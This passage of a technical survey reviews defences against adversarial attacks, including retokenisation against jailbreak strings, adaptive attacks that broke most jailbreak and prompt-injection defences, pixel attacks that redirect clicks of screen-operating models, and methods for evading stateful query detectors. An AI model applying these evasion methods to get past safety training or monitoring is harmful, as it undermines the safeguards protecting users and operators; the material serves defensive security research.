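Retokenisation changes how text is split into tokens without changing the text itself. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges common adjacent pairs into longer tokens. With BPE-dropout, the operator randomly skips a share of these merges, so the model might receive "studying" as "study" and "ing" instead of as one token. Benign text should remain readable to the model, because training data contains many broken and misspelled words, but an adversarial string may depend on one exact sequence of tokens.

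Skipping 40% of merges worked best in the tests by Jain and colleagues, but it protected the model much less than paraphrasing did. They also tried an adaptive attack whose string consists of separate characters, which leaves the defence little to split. The figures are again shares of harmful requests that the model complied with.

| Model | Merges skipped | Request alone | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
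|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | 6% | 79% | 7% |
| | 40% | 11% | 52% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | None | 31% | 95% | 77% |
| | 40% | 33% | 52% | 50% |
| Falcon-7B | None | 78% | 70% | 87% |
| | 40% | 73% | 78% | 81% |

The original attack still succeeded about half the time on Vicuna and Guanaco. On Vicuna, retokenisation also nearly doubled compliance with harmful requests that had no adversarial string. Jain and colleagues suggest that safety training teaches a model to refuse normally tokenised requests but carries over poorly to retokenised ones. They propose training with BPE-dropout to fix this.

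Retokenisation needs no second model, but it produces more tokens, which use more of the model's limited input length and more computation. It also reduced the AlpacaEval score from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco.

The adaptive attack did no better overall than the original one, but it wasn't a demanding test. Jain and colleagues optimised the attack string with dropout switched off, then applied it to the defended model. An attacker who can see token probabilities could average them over many random tokenisations during the search, as averaging attacks do with random crops.

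### Stronger adaptive attacks

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) noted that gradient-based attacks struggled against paraphrasing, but warned that researchers still needed to develop adaptive attacks to test such defences.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, provided much stronger attacks. They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. They used four methods, which differ in the feedback they need:

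| Method | Feedback | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | White-box access | 96% on RPO |
| Reinforcement learning | Probability of a target reply, for some defences combined with a classifier's safety score | 98% on RPO, 100% on Circuit Breakers and StruQ |
| Search with a language model | The system's output and a critic model's grade from 1 to 10, plus the detector's confidence where there is one | Over 95% on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, 96% on MetaSecAlign, over 90% on three detectors, 71% on a fourth |
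| Human attackers | The agent's visible reasoning and actions | At least one success in every challenge |

In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposes five prompts per session, receiving the target's reply and a score after each. Training rewards the approaches that score best. The attack is score-based because it uses token probabilities. In the search attack, a language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, guided mainly by the critic's comments and grades. Nasr and colleagues found token probabilities unhelpful for this search, while a yes-or-no result gave it no way to measure progress. Against detectors, classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe, the search also used an ordinary classification score.

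Scores can mislead the attacker even without a defence meant to distort them. In tests against StruQ, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times. This made the target more likely to copy the phrase, which raised the score without revealing much about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all successful attacks by hand for such tricks.

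Their 12 defences don't include SmoothLLM, paraphrasing or retokenisation. The closest are Spotlighting, which adds markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both are fixed input transformations in a broad sense, but they add text around the attacker's words without changing them. Their failure is therefore little evidence of how random changes to those words would affect the search.

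Many of the successful attacks were fluent passages that presented the harmful action as a normal part of the user's task. Changing a few characters or splitting tokens would probably leave such a passage intelligible, and a faithful paraphrase would keep its argument. The attacks also don't depend on tiny differences in a score, because an attacking model can make a large change after reading why its last attempt failed. I expect all three transformations to do much worse against these attacks than against GCG, though the tests don't show by how much.

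Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take, so they set no tight limit on computation. A transformation could fail their test and still slow attacks down. For example, 32 sessions of five attempts make 160 prompts, which would take 1,600 model runs under a version of SmoothLLM that makes ten copies of each prompt. But the operator would have to pay for those runs unless it charged users for them.

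### Blurred and compressed screenshots

Many language models also accept images, so attackers can use pixel changes against them, as they do against classifiers. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked two models that operate computer screens, OS-Atlas and UGround. Given a screenshot and an instruction, these models output the coordinates to click. An untargeted attack succeeds if the click lands outside the correct button or field, and a targeted attack succeeds if it lands on another element the attacker chose.

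The models write each coordinate as a number between 0 and 1,000, one digit at a time, so an error in the hundreds digit moves the click much further than an error in the last digit. The untargeted attack uses the probability of each digit to calculate an expected click position, then follows the gradient that moves this position away from the correct one. The targeted attack makes the digits of the chosen position more likely and gives the most weight to the hundreds digit. Both are white-box attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255.

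Ran and Zhao then compressed the finished screenshots with JPEG at quality 75 or blurred them slightly. Clean accuracy is the share of all unaltered screenshots on which the model clicks correctly. The attack success rates cover only screenshots on which the model clicked correctly before the attack.

| Model | Transformation | Clean accuracy | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
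| OS-Atlas | None | 84.2% | 75.1% | 44.9% |
| | JPEG | 79.3% | 19.6% | 4.6% |
| | Blur | 80.8% | 20.9% | 3.1% |
| UGround | None | 88.3% | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| | JPEG | 87.5% | 16.8% | 3.8% |
| | Blur | 87.7% | 13.1% | 2.3% |

The drop is large. Some of the remaining untargeted successes may not be due to the attack, because JPEG alone makes OS-Atlas miss at least 5.9% of the clicks it would otherwise get right.

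But the attack didn't account for either transformation when choosing the pixel changes, and Ran and Zhao say the results don't establish robustness against an attack that does. A white-box attacker could easily account for the blur, because it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood and so has an exact gradient. The blur reduces a fine chequerboard of changes from 16 brightness levels to about 0.15, but it doesn't reduce a 16-level change inside a large, evenly shifted patch, so the broad patterns that survive JPEG should also survive the blur.

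The test also used no score-based queries. An attacker without the model's weights could try screenshots made for another model, but these transferred poorly. Those made for OS-Atlas caused 17.0% of UGround's clicks to miss, and those made for UGround caused 38.6% of OS-Atlas's to miss. Targeted attacks succeeded less than 9% of the time in both directions. A query-based attacker could use digit probabilities where the interface returns them. Even without them, the written coordinates show how far each click has moved, which is a much more detailed signal than a class label. Ran and Zhao leave query-based attacks to future work.

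### Finding the image pipeline from text replies

An attacker who wants changes to an image to survive a vision-language model's resizing first has to know how the model resizes images. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues worked this out for several commercial models in *Steal the Patch Size* (2026), using only the models' text replies, without token probabilities or other scores. Label-only attackers had already identified how image classifiers process their inputs, but Hu and colleagues had to find a question whose answers would reveal the resizing.

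Most language models that accept images divide a picture into square patches and convert each patch into a token. Hu and colleagues relied on this when they showed the models grids of coloured squares and asked how many squares there were along each side. If the edges of the squares fall exactly between patches, every patch contains a single colour, so the model receives little direct evidence of an edge and its accuracy drops sharply. As the squares get larger, the drop recurs whenever their width is a multiple of the patch width.

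For Claude 3.7 the drops came at multiples of 14 pixels, which points to patches 14 pixels wide. GPT-4o showed no regular pattern at first, probably because it resizes every picture to a fixed size. If a system shrinks or enlarges a canvas of width L to width S and uses patches of width P, the drops should recur every

P · L / S

pixels on the original canvas. Hu and colleagues placed the grid on a canvas 448 pixels wide and found drops every 14 pixels, so S/P had to be 448/14 = 32. Larger canvases gave the intervals this ratio predicts.

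Several sizes still fitted, including 448 with 14-pixel patches and 512 with 16-pixel patches. To choose between them, Hu and colleagues resized pictures to each candidate size before sending them. The correct size should change the answer least, because the system then has no further resizing to do. In 320 cases, 512 gave the same answer as the original picture and 448 did not, while the reverse happened in 109. They concluded that GPT-4o resized pictures to 512 by 512 and used patches 16 pixels wide.

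The full procedure took about 48,000 queries per configuration, but 8,000, which cost roughly $10 to $50, were enough to see the pattern. Either number is far more than the 632 queries needed for an unknown resize in a classifier, but the queries only have to be made once.

Hu and colleagues then used the information in a transfer attack, prepared on three open models with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, to make the target model name a particular wrong object. An attack that didn't account for the resizing succeeded on 78.5% of pictures with GPT-4o and 13.5% with Claude 3.7. Versions tailored to one model reached 86.5% on GPT-4o and 18.5% on Claude 3.7. These versions were also designed not to fool the other model, which may have made the attack harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of knowing the pipeline.

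Hu and colleagues recommend random preprocessing as one way to hide these settings, but they didn't test it. If the operator resized each picture to a different size, the drops in accuracy would occur at different places and largely blur together. But hiding the settings would have done little to protect GPT-4o from transfer attacks, because the attack that didn't use them already succeeded more than three-quarters of the time. Random resizing would help more only if it also disrupted the attacker's changes.

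## Monitoring and limiting queries

Noise and random crops mainly increase the number of queries an attack needs, so their value depends on how many the attacker can send. By contrast, an attacker has to identify a fixed transformation only once. An operator can limit queries by capping how many each customer may send, or by watching for the long run of near-identical images that an attack produces.

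### What ten repeats cost

Suppose an attack needs 150 queries to fool an undefended model, as Square Attack typically does. If the operator adds noise and the attacker averages ten repeats at each point, a search that still takes 150 steps needs 1,500 queries. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) gives the price of commercial image services as $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries. At the higher price, averaging raises the cost of one adversarial picture from about 23 cents to $2.25, which would deter almost nobody.

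A cap on queries hinders the attacker more. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues) cites a storage estimate for the detector AdvQDet that is based on a limit of 100 queries per user. Under that limit, the attacker needs two accounts for one picture without averaging and 15 with it. A thousand pictures would require 1,500 accounts without averaging and 15,000 with it. That is a real obstacle if each account requires a valid credit card, but a minor one if an e-mail address is enough.

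A looser cap of 700 queries lets the attacker run the plain attack from one account and even repeat each query four times. In the earlier averaging example, four repeats raise the chance of identifying the right direction from 61% to 71%. A cap low enough to hinder the attacker also hinders honest customers with thousands of photographs to classify.

### Blacklight

Stateful detection avoids this problem by checking what customers send as well as how much. The service stores a compact record of past inputs and compares each new input with them. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed the first such detector. The detector keeps a separate history for each account and cancels the account when a new picture is too close, on average, to its nearest neighbours in that history. The attacker can then open another account. In tests by Feng and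 colleagues on CIFAR-10, Square Attack needed an average of two accounts to get past this detector, and NES needed 18.

Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues, in *Blacklight*, presented in 2022, keeps one record for all accounts, so switching accounts doesn't help. It also rejects individual queries instead of banning customers. For each CIFAR-10 picture it does the following:

1. It makes a copy for detection, shifts the colour values by a secret random pattern (the salt) and rounds them in steps of 50 on the 0–255 scale. The model still receives the original picture.
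2. It writes the 3,072 rounded values in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it, one value at a time, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. It computes a hash of each window, a scrambled number that is the same for identical windows and unrelated for windows that differ at all.
4. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the picture's fingerprint, and rejects the query if more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any earlier query.

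Small probes barely change the fingerprint. If NES adds random noise with a typical size of 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness level, only about 0.4% of the rounded values change. About 92% of the windows stay intact, so two fingerprints should share around 46 of their 50 hashes.

On CIFAR-10, Blacklight first detected the score-based NES attack after about two queries and flagged 98.3% of its queries overall. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero, even though the attacker continued for up to 100,000 queries. Li, Shan and colleagues also found a success rate of zero for all eight attacks they tested on four datasets. The fingerprints Blacklight stores for a million images take up only 2 GB.

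False alarms are a bigger concern. Blacklight flagged 0.37% of a million ImageNet photographs and 1.74% of the frames from a collection of celebrity videos. But *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported a rate of 31.68% on frames from the same collection. The test with the lower rate removed exact duplicates first, but those made up only 6% of the frames, so they can't explain most of the gap. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) found that Blacklight's default settings flagged nearly every sequence of stills from a fixed camera. An operator whose customers send video would probably have to change those settings.

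### Why averaging stands out

Averaging is the easiest behaviour to detect because the attacker sends exactly the same picture several times. All 50 hashes match, and even a plain hash of the file would be enough to detect the repeats.

Honest customers also resend pictures. Li, Shan and colleagues found about 1,000 pixel-identical copies in each set of 80,000 Flickr photographs, and left them out of their false-alarm figures. The operator can store the first answer and return it for any copy instead of rejecting the copy. The customer loses nothing, and the attacker gets no new random draw to average. The attacker could try changing one colour value, as with a random draw keyed to the picture, but Blacklight would catch that because one value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows.

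The attacker therefore has to make the repeats look different, which adds more noise. Lee and colleagues' attack, which tunes itself to the detector, used random changes with a standard deviation of about four brightness levels, or 0.016, to get past Blacklight on CIFAR-10. If these changes disturb the scores in the same way as the operator's noise of 0.01, the combined standard deviation is √(0.01² + 0.016²) = 0.019. The attacker then needs 3.6 times as many repeats for the same precision, or 36 instead of ten, and the 150-query attack grows to 5,400 queries. This rough estimate suggests that noise and a detector reinforce each other against averaging.

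Adding noise to the model's responses and detecting similar queries don't reinforce each other against larger probes. Raising the probe size from 0.001 to 0.016 reduces the effect of the operator's noise and also makes the queries less alike, so the attacker's easiest way to counter the noise also helps against the detector.

### Disguised and widely spaced queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner anticipated that attackers would disguise their queries, a method they named query blinding. The attacker transforms each image before sending it, for example by rotating it slightly, and uses the answer to estimate what the model would have returned for the original. Their detector withstood query blinding.

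Blacklight also mostly withstood query blinding, in which the attacker transforms each query to avoid detection. Feng and colleagues rotated each query by up to 10 degrees and shifted and zoomed it by up to 10%. Across three image datasets, five of the six attacks succeeded on at most 1% of images. Square Attack succeeded on 14% to 33%, but those successes took an average of two queries, so the detector had almost nothing to compare. Blinding works badly because the attacker is in effect applying the random-rotation defence to their own queries.

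In Feng and colleagues' attack, the attacker first sends pairs or groups of queries at various distances from each other and uses the detector's rejections to estimate the smallest spacing that the service usually accepts. The attacker then runs an ordinary attack at that spacing, replacing any query that the service still rejects.

This raised the success rate of targeted NES against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 from zero to 99%, with an average of 1,540 queries. Square Attack reached 93% with 218 queries on CIFAR-10 and 84% with 173 on ImageNet. One change that made Blacklight stricter raised its false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

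An attacker can also wait for Blacklight to clear its record, which it does periodically to save space. The attacker stops at each rejection and resumes after the next reset. Li, Shan and colleagues estimated that the fastest attack they tested would take 1,092 days with daily resets. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimated 333 days for their newer detector, based on an average attack of 6,721 queries and about 20 undetected queries a day.

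These estimates look too reassuring for score-based attacks because the averages include slow attacks. The newer detector took 17.8 queries to detect Square Attack on ImageNet. At that rate, a 150-query attack would take nine days, or 85 days with ten repeats at each point. The attacker could also attack many unrelated images at the same time.

### Detectors that examine the whole sequence

Feng and colleagues' attack keeps each query just far enough from its nearest neighbour to avoid detection. Query provenance analysis, the detector of Li, Zhang and colleagues, instead uses the connections among a whole group of queries. It builds a graph by linking each new picture to the most similar earlier one. Unrelated pictures form scattered fragments, but an attack produces a dense tree because the attacker probes around one picture, moves a step and probes again. The detector scores each graph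 for unusual similarity, and a neural network then analyses the shape of the suspicious ones.

Attacks that adapt their spacing had an average success rate of 4.08% against the detector, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight. Square Attack had the highest success rate, 20% on CIFAR-10, because it got some pictures misclassified within ten queries, and the detector doesn't evaluate a graph until it has more than 15 pictures. The false-alarm rate on video frames was 0.23%.

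That delay helped the attacker when Ali and colleagues tested the detector on 200 ImageNet pictures with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. Ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 32.5% of them, although the detector flagged 98.1% of its queries. In a run of 700 queries, that leaves about 13 unflagged, and Square Attack often needs no more than that. Changing 150 squares at once raised the success rate to 59.5%. With an ℓ2 limit the attack succeeded only 1% of the time, and Ali and colleagues criticise the original evaluation for relying mostly on ℓ2 attacks.

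GWAD, a 2025 detector, uses query-update analysis. It subtracts each query from the next to find what the attacker changed, then measures how closely successive changes point in the same direction. The pattern differs between attacks, so GWAD trains a classifier on it over 256 queries. But in Ali and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded against it on more than 99% of pictures with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, and GWAD flagged fewer than 1% of the queries. Even with a limit of 0.01, the attack succeeded on 63.8% of pictures.

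The 2026 detector of Lee and colleagues also uses the scores as evidence. It first collects groups of at least 15 similar pictures, using a more heavily randomised version of Blacklight's fingerprints. It then tests whether the score for the first picture's class is correlated over time, as it should be when an attacker is steadily pushing it down. On each of two datasets, it flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 harmless ones, which included camera stills and noisy copies of a single picture.

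Its adaptive test is less convincing. Two label-only attacks that adapted their spacing failed on all 20 pictures from each dataset within 50,000 queries. But the same attacks also failed completely against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%, so they were probably too weak there to reveal a difference between the two detectors. Lee and colleagues also didn't run an adaptive score-based attack.

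Input noise could also weaken this detector. Repeated queries of one picture with fresh noise look much like the noisy copies that the detector correctly classified as harmless, because the pictures are similar and the scores go up and down with no trend. A trend should appear once the attacker has tried enough candidates, but the noise would delay it. The operator could instead run the test on scores from the untransformed pictures, but this would require a second run of the model for each suspicious query.

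### A detector combined with random crops

Ali and colleagues seem to have run the only experiment that pairs a stateful detector with a random input transformation. Their detector was AdvQDet, which compares pictures using a neural network trained to recognise altered copies. When it finds a close match, it returns the stored answer for the earlier picture. An attacker who sends a slightly altered picture therefore measures a difference of zero between the two answers.

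AdvQDet detected most attacks within three queries, and ordinary Square Attack succeeded on only 4.5% of 200 ImageNet pictures, all on the first query. To evade it, Ali and colleagues built an attack that surrounds the centre of the picture with the border of a different photograph in each query, averages over three borders, and restores the original border at the end. They then added random crops to the defence, which remove part of the border and make the queries look more alike again.

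Each run used up to 700 queries. The attacker started again with new random choices after each run, and the success rates are cumulative.

| Runs | Largest ℓ∞ limit | Success, AdvQDet alone | Success, AdvQDet with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 0.07 | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 22 | 0.09 | 75.5% | 49.0% |

The crops nearly halved the success rate at the usual limit of 0.05. The attacker recovered some of this loss by using 5,000 queries, seven times as many as before, averaging over 20 borders and attacking a smaller central area. These changes raised the single-run success rate modestly, from 11% to 17%.

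The comparison doesn't include crops without the detector, so it can't show how much of the protection comes from the combination. Crops also counter this attack unusually well because the attack depends on the borders. Noise would leave the borders in place, and nobody seems to have tested noise with a detector.

AdvQDet can also give ordinary users the answer to somebody else's picture when it makes a false match. On a set of German traffic signs, it wrongly matched 90.7% of the 30 km/h signs with signs of another class, and a stricter threshold reduced this only to 31.8%.
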